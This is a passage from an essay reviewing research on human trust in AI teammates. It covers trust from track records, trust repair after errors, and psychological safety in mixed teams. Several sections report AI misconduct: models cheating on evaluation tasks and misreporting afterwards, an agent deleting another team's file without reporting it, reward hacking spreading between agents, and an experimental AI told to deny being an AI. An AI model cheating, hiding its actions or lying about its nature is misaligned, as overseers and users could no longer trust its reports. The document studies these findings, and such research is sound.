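Wood (2026) makes the philosophical case for this view in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*. Wood writes mainly about soldiers who work with AI, because they have little time to decide and a mistake can kill someone.

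People trust each other in every sense of the word although they can't see into one another's minds, so trust can't require transparency. Dogs are opaque too, and soldiers have long relied on them in war. Wood thinks this trust comes from familiarity. Owners often trust their dog more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows far more about why dogs behave as they do. Pilots and tank commanders who use the same machine every day can often sense that something is wrong with it before they can say what.

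An opaque machine can also earn trust through testing. Wood imagines a military system that works as intended in many different tests and holds back whenever the target is unclear or many civilians might die. People could reasonably trust such a system without knowing how it reaches its decisions.

Explanations don't remove the need for this kind of trust, because an explanation doesn't help someone who doesn't believe it. Wood adds that a bad explanation can do more harm than none. Users of a machine that explains nothing at least know that they must judge for themselves, but if a machine explains everything, some of its explanations will strike users as wrong or misleading, and they may then trust it less than a machine that never offered any. Wood is concerned with users who notice a bad explanation, but the experiments on false trust suggest that many don't.

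Wood proposes that people who work with opaque machines should think of themselves as handlers rather than users. The handler of a military dog trains with it and is responsible for what it does. The handler of an AI system would take part in its training, learn what data it is trained on and what mistakes it makes, and deliberately try to cause more of them. For a saxophonist, this would mean rehearsing with a piano program while its developers are still training it, and trying to make it fail.

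A handler with this experience would know a lot about the machine, so the proposal is closer to transparency than you would expect from the argument for it. She still couldn't tell why the network produced a particular chord, but she would know what music it had learned from and where it tended to go wrong. Wood accepts that understandable information helps a handler who already knows a system, and objects only to the hope that explanations alone will create trust.

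The example of the dog owner shows that familiarity raises trust, but not that it makes trust more accurate. The psychologist may be right to trust the dog less than the owner does. Wood concedes that owners don't always predict their pets' behaviour as well as experts do, and that prediction takes some technical knowledge. Also, a dog may misbehave out of fear or frenzy, which its handler can learn to recognise, whereas a machine may fail because of a programming error or bad training data, without any warning in its earlier behaviour.

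### Which qualities people can judge from behaviour

Whether a record can replace an explanation depends on what someone wants to know. Wood borrows four aspects of trust from the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who studied the words people use to express it. Someone deciding whether to trust a partner may want to know whether it is capable, reliable, ethical or sincere. Malle and Ullman call the first two performance trust and the last two moral trust. In the terms of Mayer and colleagues, performance trust is mostly about ability and moral trust is mostly about integrity, while benevolence has no exact counterpart.

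A machine's capability is the easiest quality to judge from its record. If a piano program has followed the saxophonist into a distant key even once, it can do so, unless it was lucky. She needs many more attempts, in varied conditions, to judge its reliability.

Ethical conduct is harder to judge because it shows only when a machine has the chance to behave badly. Wood describes a targeting system that finds and hits enemy vehicles without checking for civilians nearby. Another system might strike less reliably because it holds back when civilians are present. Counting only successful strikes would give the more dangerous system the higher score. Similarly, a program that has only accompanied a soloist has had no occasion to drown out another player's solo, so its clean record is little evidence that it wouldn't.

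Sincerity is the hardest of the four. Wood says it is unclear how an AI could be sincere at all, since people may regard any sign of sincerity as something a programmer put there. A record can still at least show whether a machine's reports match what it did. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes such a check by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which gave models hacking tasks with rules about what they could attack. A monitoring program searched their reasoning and actions for violations. Every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. When researchers asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, they did not consistently admit it, and they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

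A model may sometimes have misunderstood the rules, so an inaccurate report doesn't prove that it meant to deceive, but it is still a reason not to rely on the machine's own account. The institute could identify the false reports because it had a full log of what each model did, which an ordinary teammate seldom has.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the piano program has played 30 sessions without a serious failure. If it fails with probability *p* in each session, independently of the others, the chance of 30 clean sessions is (1 − *p*)³⁰. That chance is 21% for a program that fails in one session out of twenty, and 4% for one that fails in one out of ten.

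Statisticians conventionally rule out any failure rate that would produce a failure-free record less than 5% of the time. After *n* sessions without a failure, the highest rate they can't rule out is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large.

| Sessions without a failure | Highest failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

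The saxophonist's best guess should be lower than the upper limit. If she initially considered every failure rate equally likely, she should put the chance of a failure in the next session at 1 in 32, or about 3%. That is probably low enough for a routine session, but she might want a lower risk for a televised concert.

These figures hold only if the program stays the same. If its developer replaced the network after session 25, the saxophonist has played only five sessions with the new version, and five sessions without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%. She may assume that the new version resembles the old one, and she will often be right, but she is then relying on the developer's care, which her 30 sessions did not test.

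The situations also have to stay the same, and they usually change when someone takes a creative risk. Perhaps the saxophonist moved to a distant key in only three of the 30 sessions. The program followed her each time, but three successes are compatible with a failure rate of 63%. If she has always kept to the agreed chords, she has no record for the risk she is considering. Wood similarly warns that new environments will always be difficult for AI systems and that a good handler knows this.

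Machines have an advantage over human partners in building up a record because copies of a program are identical. A hundred bands that used the same version and played similar music could pool 30 clean sessions each into a record of 3,000, which would lower the upper limit to 0.1%. But identical copies also share their faults, and Wood warns that a mistake in a networked system can spread to many machines.

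### How conduct varies between models

Public testing gives people evidence about a model that they could not easily collect themselves. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the software that scores their work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent whose job was to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

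| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios, and the figures are imprecise. According to Faisal, the true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could be between 1.2% and 7.8%. The difference between 0.8% and 4.1% may therefore be partly due to chance, but the difference between 4.1% and 50.9% is much too large to be explained by chance.

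A user can infer little from the developer's name, since Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Experience with one version is also an imperfect guide to the next. Someone who had learned to watch Claude Opus 5 closely might be more suspicious of Opus 5.5 than necessary. An update that made a model behave worse would be more dangerous, because a user's good experience with the earlier version would make her less likely to check.

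A model's behavior can also depend on its teammates. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on six leading models, with about 20,000 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% cheated if the record showed that the teammate's cheat had been accepted. The cheating also carried over to new problems with an empty record, where the rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had earlier seen an empty record.

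These teams had no human members. But when a person who has worked with one agent for months adds a second, the first agent's situation changes, and its clean record may no longer predict how it will behave.

### Five weeks with the same AI teammate

Most experiments on human-AI teams last an hour or less, which is too short for people to learn much from an AI's record. In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) followed 48 undergraduates in 17 teams over several weeks of a university course. In each session, a team spent about ten minutes solving a problem in a text chat with an AI teammate called Alex Ivy, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A separate program monitored the conversation and had Alex contribute without being asked when, for instance, the group agreed too quickly or someone fell silent.

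The researchers randomly assigned nine teams a "Cognitive" Alex, which used what-if questions to challenge easy agreement. The other eight had a "Supportive" Alex, which invited quiet members to speak and pointed out overlooked contributions, but could not propose solutions or judge ideas. Alex kept the same role throughout but did not remember individual students.

Students rated the Supportive Alex less helpful in every session. Within each team, ratings were higher in sessions where Alex wrote more. Students' trust in AI before the study did not predict their ratings or how those ratings changed. This fits the model of Mayer and colleagues, since the students could now judge Alex by its behaviour.

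Nixon and colleagues conclude that students continually adjusted their judgement to the AI's behaviour. Their evidence for this is narrow, because the behaviour was the number of words the AI, Alex, wrote. Calibrated trust would depend on the quality of Alex's contributions, and a long contribution may be no better than a short one. The weekly ratings also measured helpfulness, not trust.

The teams' view of their own collaboration changed more slowly. After each session, students answered three questions about whether their team had combined different ideas, built on each other's ideas and dealt with disagreements. Teams with the Supportive Alex began below the others and ended above them. Positive emotional words in the students' spoken reflections followed the same pattern. When the researchers randomly reshuffled which teams had which Alex, a reversal this strong appeared only about 1.5%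 of the time in the survey answers and 1.7% in the reflections.

The Supportive Alex may have slowly taught teams to include everyone. But some students called it an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man", and their teams may instead have grown closer by putting up with it together. Teams that found Alex less helpful did tend to improve more, with a correlation of .64, but there were too few teams for the researchers to separate this from the effect of Alex's role.

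Changes to Alex may also have caused the reversal. The researchers revised both versions after the first session, when the instructor gave them feedback. They argue that this can't explain the reversal because both versions changed at the same time, but the revision could have helped one version more than the other. The Supportive teams' low starting point comes from the session before the revision, so part of their improvement may come from working with an improved Alex.

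The reversal also rests on only four sessions. Nixon and colleagues left out the third because of a technical fault, and the sixth because its task instructions were much longer. They noticed the pattern in the same data they used to test it, and they say confirming it will take a new study with the analysis planned in advance. Their more secure finding is that people's opinions of the machine and of the team can move in different directions, so an experimenter who measures only one of these, and only once, may be misled.

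### Why trust falls in some studies and rises in others

In *AI-teaming*, a review of research on human-AI teams, Schmutz, Outland and colleagues (2024) found that trust in an AI teammate tends to fall over time, whereas trust in human-only teams grows. They attribute the fall to people overestimating what the AI can do and then seeing how it performs. They also found that people generally trust a new human teammate more than a new AI one. These findings can both be true if people expect less from an AI than from a person, but still more than the AI can deliver.

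Suppose a machine gives good advice 80% of the time. One newcomer expects 95% and another expects 60%, and each holds her belief as firmly as if she had already seen 20 pieces of advice. After 20 more, of which 16 are good, the optimist's estimate is 35 out of 40, or 87.5%, and the pessimist's is 28 out of 40, or 70%. After 100 pieces of advice, 80 of them good, their estimates are 82.5% and 76.7%, both closer to the machine's true rate.

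Falling trust can therefore be a good sign. Whether trust falls or rises depends on where people start. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), 12 teams worked with an AI agent over several sessions, and their members undervalued it at first but rated it more highly later. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people who began with high trust tended to lower it after using the system, while those who began with medium trust tended to raise it. That looks like calibration, but it may be partly a statistical effect, because someone who gives an unusually high rating one day will probably give a more ordinary one the next, whatever happens in between.

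Some reported declines in trust also depend on how the data are analyzed. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), participants' trust fell over 15 examples, but the decline was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for what they had told different groups about the system's limitations.

People can learn more from experience than how good a machine is on average. *Learning to Trust* (2026) describes an experiment in which people repeatedly judged an AI's answers using its stated confidence. For some participants, the researchers distorted the confidence, and for others they reversed it, so that the AI was more often right when it reported low confidence. Every group became better at judging the answers over the trials, so apparently people could learn to read even a reversed signal correctly. The musicians who played with a reversed face had only three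 minutes with it and perhaps no clear way to tell whether the program's confidence had been justified.

Learning to trust a machine from its record depends on finding out how its choices turned out. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reports research by Lu and Yin, who found that people with little feedback on an AI's performance fall back on rules of thumb, which can lead them to rely on it too much or too little. A chess game gives a result within hours, but a team that uses an AI to choose between two designs may never learn how the rejected one would have done, so several years of work together may add little to the AI's record.

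### Trust after an error

Researchers have mostly studied four kinds of statement that a robot can make after letting someone down, which *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) lists as apologies, denials, explanations and promises. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) gives examples of explanations that researchers wrote for a delivery robot. A short one was "I mixed up the room numbers, causing the wrong delivery." A longer one blamed a smudge on the robot's cameras and added that a staff member had cleaned the lens.

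Apologies often restore trust between people. *Apologies Repair Trust via Perceived Trustworthiness and Negative Emotions* describes experiments with trust games, in which one player risks money hoping that another will return a fair share. Adults who received an apology after a betrayal were more likely to trust the same partner again.

The results for machines are less encouraging. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a review that found mixed results for all four kinds of statement. It also cites experiments with repeated errors, in which none of the four brought trust back to its original level. According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), apologies, explanations and promises become less effective as errors accumulate. Trust also drops more sharply when a robot breaks a promise than when it makes another mistake after a simpler attempt to repair trust. If a chatbot has no memory of past sessions,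 any promise it makes to do better is lost when the session ends.

Trust also depends on what the machine blames for its failure. *WSM-Aware HRI* reports experiments in which a robot that apologised and accepted the fault regained more trust than one that denied it, and in some cases a denial was worse than saying nothing. But *When Robots Say No* describes a navigation task in which an explanation that blamed outside circumstances repaired trust best, and one that blamed a lack of integrity was least effective. These results are hard to reconcile, and the situations differed in many ways. Studies of people suggest that the best response depends on the type of offence. In *Denial and Empathy*, people accused of a breach of integrity seemed more honest if they denied it while showing empathy.

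All of these studies treat the recovery of trust as success, whether or not the trust is warranted. A designer who wanted only to restore trust might have the robot blame outside circumstances for every failure. The user would be better off knowing the true cause, even if it made her trust the robot less.

Some people pay more attention to what a machine does after an error than to what it says. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) measured people's trust in a robot at the start, after a success, after a staged failure and after an apology. Optimistic participants accepted a single error as normal and were largely indifferent to the apology. Pessimistic participants cared most about seeing the robot correct the problem. Even two errors made people less willing to give the robot another task, so the researchers suggest that after repeated errors it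 should automatically ask a person to confirm what it is doing.

*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) reports that chatbot users broadly prefer an apology that explains the mistake, but disagree about the right apology for a hallucination, which is when a language model states something it has made up. One reason may be that a hallucination has no easily identified cause, such as a smudged lens. The developers may not know why the model invented that particular fact, and the model's own explanation may be no more reliable than the reports of the models that cheated in the institute's tests.

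Trust is harder to repair when people don't know why a machine failed, because they can't tell whether anyone has fixed the problem. Suppose the piano program fails to follow the saxophonist into a new key, and she considers two causes equally likely. One is a loose cable, which the technician has since replaced. If that was the cause, the program will now fail only 2% of the time. The other is a weakness in the network, which would make it fail 30% of the time. If she knew it was the cable, she could take the same risk again that evening. Because she doesn't know, she has to expect a failure rate of 16%, and the program would have to follow her nine times in a row before she could be 95% sure the cable was to blame. If she changes key in only one session out of ten, that will take about ninety sessions.

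## What a machine member does to trust and openness in the group

A machine can affect how people in a group treat one another, as well as how they treat the machine. A saxophonist who rehearses alone with a piano program only has to decide how far to trust it. In a band, the other players see what happens when she relies on it. If the program fails to follow her into a new key, the bassist may stop taking chances too, and the drummer may wonder why she trusted it.

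### When a third member joins a pair

*Unveiling Team Emergent States in the Age of Human-AI Teaming*, by Greta Ontrup and colleagues, describes a laboratory experiment in which pairs of people worked together for 20 minutes. A third member, either a person or an AI, then joined them for another 20-minute task. RC Trust (2026), the research centre where Ontrup works, describes the tasks as creative brainstorming. The analysis covers 67 teams and 134 people, or two per team, so it apparently leaves out the human newcomers.

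Social identity theory holds that people define themselves partly by the groups they belong to and distinguish members from outsiders. The researchers therefore expected people to feel less like a team if the newcomer was an AI. Teams with an AI did have lower cohesion and lower team identification, which is how much members think of the team as "we". Trust in the team and members' own ratings of its performance helped to explain these differences. People also identified less with the AI than with their human partner. Psychological safety did not differ significantly between the two kinds of team.

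RC Trust takes this to mean that working with an AI doesn't necessarily make people less comfortable contributing ideas. The strength of this evidence depends on how small a difference the experiment could have detected. For the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% level, the true difference has to be about 2.8 times its standard error. If about half of the 67 teams had an AI, that is 2.8 × √(1/33 + 1/34), or about 0.68 standard deviations of the team averages.

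Team averages vary less than individual answers, so the figure of 0.68 standard deviations is smaller when measured against the spread of individual answers. *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025) reported how much answers to Edmondson's questionnaire varied in a much larger experiment. On a scale where individual answers have a standard deviation of about 1, the variance was 0.149 between groups and 0.788 within them. If Ontrup's teams varied in the same way, the average of two members would have a standard deviation of √(0.149 + 0.788/2), or 0.74. Ontrup's experiment could then reliably detect a difference of about 0.68 × 0.74, or half the standard deviation of individual answers, which is somewhat more than half a point on a seven-point scale.

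The experiment could easily have missed a loss of safety smaller than that. It had less than a 40% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.3 standard deviations. If the researchers compared each pair's safety ratings before and after the newcomer arrived, and the ratings in the two rounds had a correlation of .6, the detectable difference would fall to about 0.4 standard deviations. The result is therefore good evidence against a collapse in psychological safety but weak evidence against a modest decline. It also doesn't establish that an AI harms cohesion more than safety, because one of two similar declines can be statistically significant while the other is not.

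Safety might hold up even when cohesion falls. Edmondson distinguished the two in her original study, and people can feel less attached to a team without expecting it to punish them for a bad idea. Some people may also worry less about looking foolish in front of a machine. Or they may have answered with their human partner in mind, since the questionnaire refers to "members of this team" and each person has to decide whether the AI is one. The questionnaire measured how safe people felt, and people who feel equally safe may still voice fewer ideas.

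Findings on trust are also mixed. *Would you trust an AI team member* (Georganta, 2024) compared human-AI teams with all-human ones in two experiments. In the first, with 247 teams of two, people trusted an AI teammate less than a human one because they saw it as less trustworthy, not because they saw it as less similar to themselves. In the second, with 106 teams of three, teams with an AI did not differ from all-human teams in trust or performance, according to PsyPost's *Trust in human vs AI teammates depends on team size, study finds*.

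The experiments do not fully support the headline, because they recruited different people and did not directly compare pairs with groups of three. The second experiment was also smaller. If both split their teams evenly, the smallest difference it could reliably detect was about one and a half times as large as in the first. A third person may well weaken the effect of an AI on trust, but the smaller number of teams could also explain why the difference disappeared.

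People may expect less of an AI teammate than of a human one before they have worked with either. In *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates* (2024), 127 people read about an imaginary team that was gaining a new member. They rated the newcomer as less trustworthy if it was an AI, and reported less affective trust, which is based on emotional ties. No participant had an actual teammate, so the experiment measured only first impressions. Schmutz and colleagues reviewed the wider research and concluded that adding an AI teammate often reduces trust, communication and coordination.

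### Supportive and contrarian AI teammates

People who know that a teammate is an AI react both to that fact and to how it behaves. Yan and colleagues separated the two by hiding the AI. They recruited people online and analysed the answers of 905 people in 572 groups of three. Some groups had three people, others two people and one AI, and the rest one person and two AIs. The researchers did not tell participants that a teammate might be a machine, and every member, human or AI, appeared in the text chat as Kevin, Stuart or Bob.

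Each participant worked on a task alone, discussed it with the group for ten minutes, and then did it again alone. One task was to rank twelve objects by how useful they would be after a plane crash in a frozen forest. Another was to decide whether a self-driving car should sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians. The creative task was to invent the plot of a film about an artificial general intelligence.

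The AI had instructions to pass as human. It wrote no more than 20 words at a time, made occasional spelling mistakes, and denied being an AI if anyone asked. About every 25 seconds, it had a 50% chance of sending a message. Its instructions came in two versions that differed only in manner. A supportive AI praised ideas, thanked people, asked for their opinions and disagreed gently. A contrarian AI was sceptical, challenged or dismissed suggestions, and interrupted when the others began to agree.

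Participants could hardly tell which teammates were machines. When asked afterwards, they correctly identified 31% of the AIs but also mistook 28% of the humans for AIs. They took just over half of the AIs for people and were unsure about the rest. Many suspected that a teammate was a machine but had little idea which one, although the question itself may have prompted some of the suspicion.

The table gives the average psychological safety in each kind of group. Zero is the average for all participants, and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

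| Group | Film plot | Car dilemma | Survival ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 0.19 | −0.02 | 0.18 |
| Two people, one contrarian AI | −0.48 | −0.09 | −0.13 |
| Two people, one supportive AI | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| One person, two contrarian AIs | −0.69 | −0.61 | −0.42 |
| One person, two supportive AIs | −0.01 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| One person, one AI of each kind | 0.24 | −0.19 | −0.26 |

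In the creative task, people felt much less safe in a group with one contrarian AI than in an all-human group, by 0.67 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 1.01). With one supportive AI, they felt slightly safer than in an all-human group, by 0.15 standard deviations, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Yan and colleagues write that contrarian AIs reliably reduced safety across the three tasks, but their main estimate comes from the creative task alone. With one contrarian AI, the drop was 0.31 in the survival task and only 0.07 in the car dilemma. The drop may be larger in creative work. People expect disagreement about a moral dilemma, but they may take it more personally when an AI dismisses a plot twist they have just made up. However, the difference between the tasks was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, so it could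 be due to chance.

With two contrarian AIs, the drop was between 0.58 and 0.88 in every task. The person in each of these groups had no human teammate and faced a majority that disagreed with nearly everything, so this condition provides little evidence about how an AI affects the way people treat one another.

The results suggest that a machine's manner can matter more than the fact that it is a machine. The two versions of the AI had the same abilities and the same disguise, but their effects on safety in the creative task differed by 0.82 standard deviations. Groups with one supportive AI differed much less from all-human groups. However, no human teammates had instructions to be contrarian, so the experiment can't show whether a contrarian person would have done as much harm. It also compared a supportive AI with people who behaved however they liked.

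"Contrarian" also covers both disagreement and rudeness, which a designer would want to separate. Yan and colleagues describe both versions of the AI as constructive, but the contrarian one was instructed to be blunt, mildly dismissive and sometimes annoyed, with replies such as "whatever". A machine that politely argued the other side might not make anyone feel unsafe. The researchers counted the AI's words that expressed politeness, conflict, positive emotion and so on, and found that these counts explained little of the drop in safety. But word counts can't show whether a remark dismissed an idea that somebody had just offered, so rudeness remains a likely explanation.

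Disagreement may have had benefits too. In the survival task, people who worked with one contrarian AI improved their rankings by 0.85 standard deviations more than people in all-human groups. Those with two supportive AIs also improved more, by 0.62, so the benefit did not come only from dissent.

Two raters who didn't know which groups included an AI judged the quality of the discussions. In the creative task, they gave lower marks to groups with one contrarian AI than to all-human groups, and higher marks to groups with one supportive AI. The raters scored the whole chat, including the AI's messages, so an AI that kept welcoming other people's ideas would raise the score even if the people behaved no differently. The higher marks therefore don't confirm that people opened up more with a supportive teammate.

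### Hidden identity and hidden reasons

The disguise in this experiment is different from the opacity that makes a machine partner hard to work with. Suppose the saxophonist hears a piano behind a curtain and may not know whether a person or a program is playing it. If someone told her it was a program, she would still not know whether it would follow her into a new key. A program could also pass for a person while announcing every key change before making it.

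Neither Yan and colleagues' experiment nor Ontrup's is direct evidence about opacity. Yan and colleagues hid only which teammates were machines. Participants could see the reasons a teammate, human or AI, chose to type, and nothing more, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have felt safer if the AI had displayed its confidence or its plans. Ontrup's participants apparently knew that the newcomer was an AI, but she compared a human with an AI, not an AI that showed its reasons with one that hid them.

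Knowing which members are machines can still matter a lot. A curt reply from a person may mean that she is annoyed, while one from a program may mean only that its developer limited it to 20 words. A member who doesn't know that Kevin is a program may conclude from such a reply that people in the group don't like her ideas. If she knew, she might shrug off the reply or ask someone to change the program's settings.

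Believing that a teammate is a machine seems to affect teamwork even when the belief is wrong. *What Happens When Humans Believe Their Teammate is an AI?* describes a teamwork simulation with 46 all-human teams, in which some participants believed at least one teammate was a machine. In interviews afterwards, they described working together in different terms from members of teams that knew everyone was human. The teams differed only in what people believed. Because the evidence comes from interviews, it doesn't measure how much trust or openness changed.

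To separate the effects of manner, identity and opacity, an experiment would have to vary whether the AI is friendly or dismissive, whether its teammates know it is an AI, and whether it shows how confident it is. The combinations make eight kinds of group, so the experiment would need far more than 67 teams.

### How an AI's words and topics spread

A machine can also influence how people talk to each other after they have stopped using it. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) tested this in two randomised experiments. In the first, 97 people used ChatGPT to answer five customer complaints. Hidden instructions made the chatbot's suggestions warm and empathetic for some people and formal for the others. "Sorry" was common in the warm suggestions and "regarding" in the formal ones. Each person then spoke with an interviewer for about five minutes about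 how a team should handle complaints. The interviewer did not know which version of the chatbot the person had used.

People who have just written about complaints will use words like "response" and "please" whichever chatbot they had. To allow for this, the researchers counted how many words in each of a person's remarks had appeared in their own chatbot's messages, and how many had appeared in the chatbot messages of someone from the other group. The averages were 3.00 and 2.79, a small but statistically significant difference, so the chatbot's style did carry over into conversation. Riedl and colleagues describe the difference as about one extra word in a typical 20-word remark, but 0.21 is closer to one extra word in every five remarks.

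In the second experiment, 20 teams, with 69 people in total, spent 40 minutes on a video call solving a puzzle about cursed treasure chests. Every few minutes they heard a message from an AI assistant called the Puzzle Master. It gave useful hints to half of the teams and misleading or irrelevant ones to the rest, in either a human-sounding or a robotic voice. The messages were recordings, so the assistant could not respond to the team.

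Teams took up some of the assistant's vocabulary. After it sent a message, their use of its terms for the main parts of the puzzle rose by 6 percentage points on average, and by 15 points when the assistant was helpful and sounded human. They also talked more about whatever it had just mentioned. The researchers compared each of these changes with what the team was doing at other times and with terms the assistant had not just used, so the messages probably caused them. Yet most participants did not trust the assistant much, and 77% did not consider it part of the team.

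A machine may therefore influence what a group pays attention to without having earned its trust. This could reduce openness, because a team discussing what the assistant has just brought up is not voicing half-formed ideas about something else. The experiment did not measure whether people held back ideas, so this is only a possibility. A good hint may also be worth the interruption.

The findings about the group's feelings are less secure. Riedl and colleagues used pronouns as a sign of cohesion, since close groups tend to say "we" more. By this measure, teams were most cohesive when the assistant was unhelpful and sounded robotic, and cohesion was poor when it was unhelpful and sounded human. The researchers think people find it easier to unite against an obvious outsider. But there were only five teams of each kind, and the counts pooled everything said in all five, so one talkative team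 could have had a large influence. Every team had an assistant, so the experiment can't show whether having one made any team more or less cohesive.

If this account is right, it may help explain why an AI seemed to weaken cohesion in Ontrup's experiment. The AI joined as the third member, so people rating the team's closeness had to include a teammate they felt little connection with. People on the video calls, by contrast, could leave out the Puzzle Master and use "we" to mean only the humans. Something similar may have happened in the five-week study of students, where some teams perhaps grew closer by putting up with an AI they found annoying.

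### Trust and distrust picked up from colleagues

Most people form their view of a new machine partly from what others tell them. A bassist who has never played with the piano program will probably ask the saxophonist what it is like. The answer gives him some basis for trusting or distrusting the program before he takes any risk himself.

In an online experiment reported in *You, Me, and the AI* (2025), people with work experience judged an AI teammate more trustworthy if a human teammate considered it trustworthy. An observational study in the same paper, with money at stake, found the same pattern in people's behaviour towards an AI with a physical body. In both studies, the link disappeared when people thought the human teammate was not very trustworthy.

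The experiment is better evidence that opinions spread, because in the observational study, two teammates who watched the same machine would tend to reach similar views even if they ignored each other. But watching the same machine wouldn't explain why their agreement depended on how trustworthy the colleague seemed, so some influence between them is likely.

Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams*, also found that a colleague's opinion of the AI spreads more readily if people trust the colleague. The researchers interviewed 36 people who had each worked with one AI and one other person. The participants' accounts suggest how this influence might work but can't measure how strong it is.

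Distrust may spread more easily than trust. In a laboratory experiment by Duan and colleagues, linked pairs of teams flew simulated reconnaissance aircraft. Each team had two people and an AI. People came to trust or distrust their own team's AI by working with it, but distrust also spread between teams by word of mouth. People tended to favour members of their own team when deciding whom to believe. The 40 participants made up only about ten pairs of teams, so the finding needs a larger test.

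If people mostly talk about a machine's failures, one failure could hurt its reputation more than many successes help it. Suppose that five members of a band each play ten sessions with a program that fails in one session out of twenty. The chance that at least one of them sees a failure is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%, so nearly every such band would hear that the program is unreliable, although it works 95% of the time. Sharing complete records would prevent this, because the band would also hear about the good sessions, 47 or 48 on average.

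A respected colleague can also lead a group to trust a machine too much. If the other four band members rely on the saxophonist's recommendation, their agreement reflects only one person's judgement of the program. Anyone who has doubts must then disagree with her friends as well as the program.

People may not show these doubts in the way they talk. In *Less Trust, More Mirroring Words* (2025), 42 people played a game with an AI and a human teammate whom the researchers had told to express high, neutral or low trust in the AI. People mirrored words more when trust was lower. Together with the treasure-chest experiment, this suggests that a team can take up a machine's vocabulary without trusting it.

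### Doubts after an AI makes a mistake

Suppose an analyst uses a chatbot to summarise customer interviews, and her team plans a product around one quotation from the summary. A month later, they discover that no customer said it. The team now has reason to doubt the chatbot. Some members may also doubt the analyst, who perhaps should have checked the quotation, and others may doubt themselves for believing the summary.

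Seth and Edmondson (2026), in *How to Foster Psychological Safety When AI Erodes Trust on Your Team*, call this kind of problem *trust ambiguity*. They argue that AI errors undermine people's confidence both in the AI's output and in their own judgement. Their point extends naturally to doubt about the colleague who used the tool. They also argue that because an AI's workings are hidden, a team finds it harder to make sense of an AI error together and decide who is accountable than it would after a human mistake. Their article offers an argument and advice for managers but does not report an experiment.

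Doubt can spread to someone who did nothing wrong. Suppose that on a task like this the chatbot makes a serious error 10% of the time, the analyst mishandles it 5% of the time, and the colleague who reads the summary misunderstands it 5% of the time, all independently. The chance of at least one of these errors is 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 18.8%.

| Possible cause | Before anyone notices a problem | After something goes wrong | If a log shows the chatbot's error |
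|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot made an error | 10% | 53% | 100% |
| The analyst mishandled it | 5% | 27% | 5% |
| The reader misunderstood | 5% | 27% | 5% |

Once the reader knows that something went wrong, she should think it more than five times as likely as before that the analyst made a mistake, and the same goes for herself. If a log then shows that the chatbot invented the quotation, both figures return to 5%. The log helps the team's trust in the analyst more than its trust in the chatbot. Without it, the analyst remains under suspicion for an error that was probably not hers. (The percentages in the middle column add up to more than 100 because more than one thing can go wrong at once.)

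A real team may find it harder to clear the analyst of blame, because checking the chatbot was part of her job. A log that shows the invented quotation also shows that she passed it on, so she may be reluctant to share it, especially in a team that holds mistakes against people.

*The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance* describes an experiment in which some participants had an AI teammate that acted unethically during a series of missions. This reduced their trust in the AI, but by the third mission that trust had returned to its first-mission level. The AI's behaviour mostly made no difference to their trust in their human teammates, although people felt less fear, paranoia and scepticism towards them when the AI behaved ethically. Earlier studies, in which the AI's failures were of competence, not ethics, had different results.

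That is some evidence that people can doubt a machine without losing much trust in one another, even if a little suspicion spreads. But when an AI teammate does something unethical on its own, it is fairly clear who is responsible. Trust ambiguity is more likely when a person chose the tool, wrote the instructions and presented the result. A fairer test would present teams with the same error in both situations, let some of them see a log, and ask how much they trust the AI, the colleague and their own judgement.

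Seth and Edmondson advise leaders to treat the introduction of AI as something the team has to learn together. Leaders should encourage experiments, admit their own mistakes, agree in advance with the team on how to handle failures, and protect the connections between people. This fits Edmondson's research on human teams, whose members learned more when they could admit errors safely. It is uncertain whether the advice works as well with AI, because everyone on those teams could explain what they had done. If the analyst feels safe enough to say that she never compared the quotation with the recordings, the team can agree to check next time. But the team still won't know why the chatbot made up the quotation, or how often it has done so before.

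## Creative risk and originality with a machine partner

Trust and psychological safety help a creative team mainly by making people bolder. But researchers who study creative work with AI have seldom measured boldness. They usually measure how good or original the results are, which is easier but doesn't show what anyone risked.

### How to tell that someone took a risk

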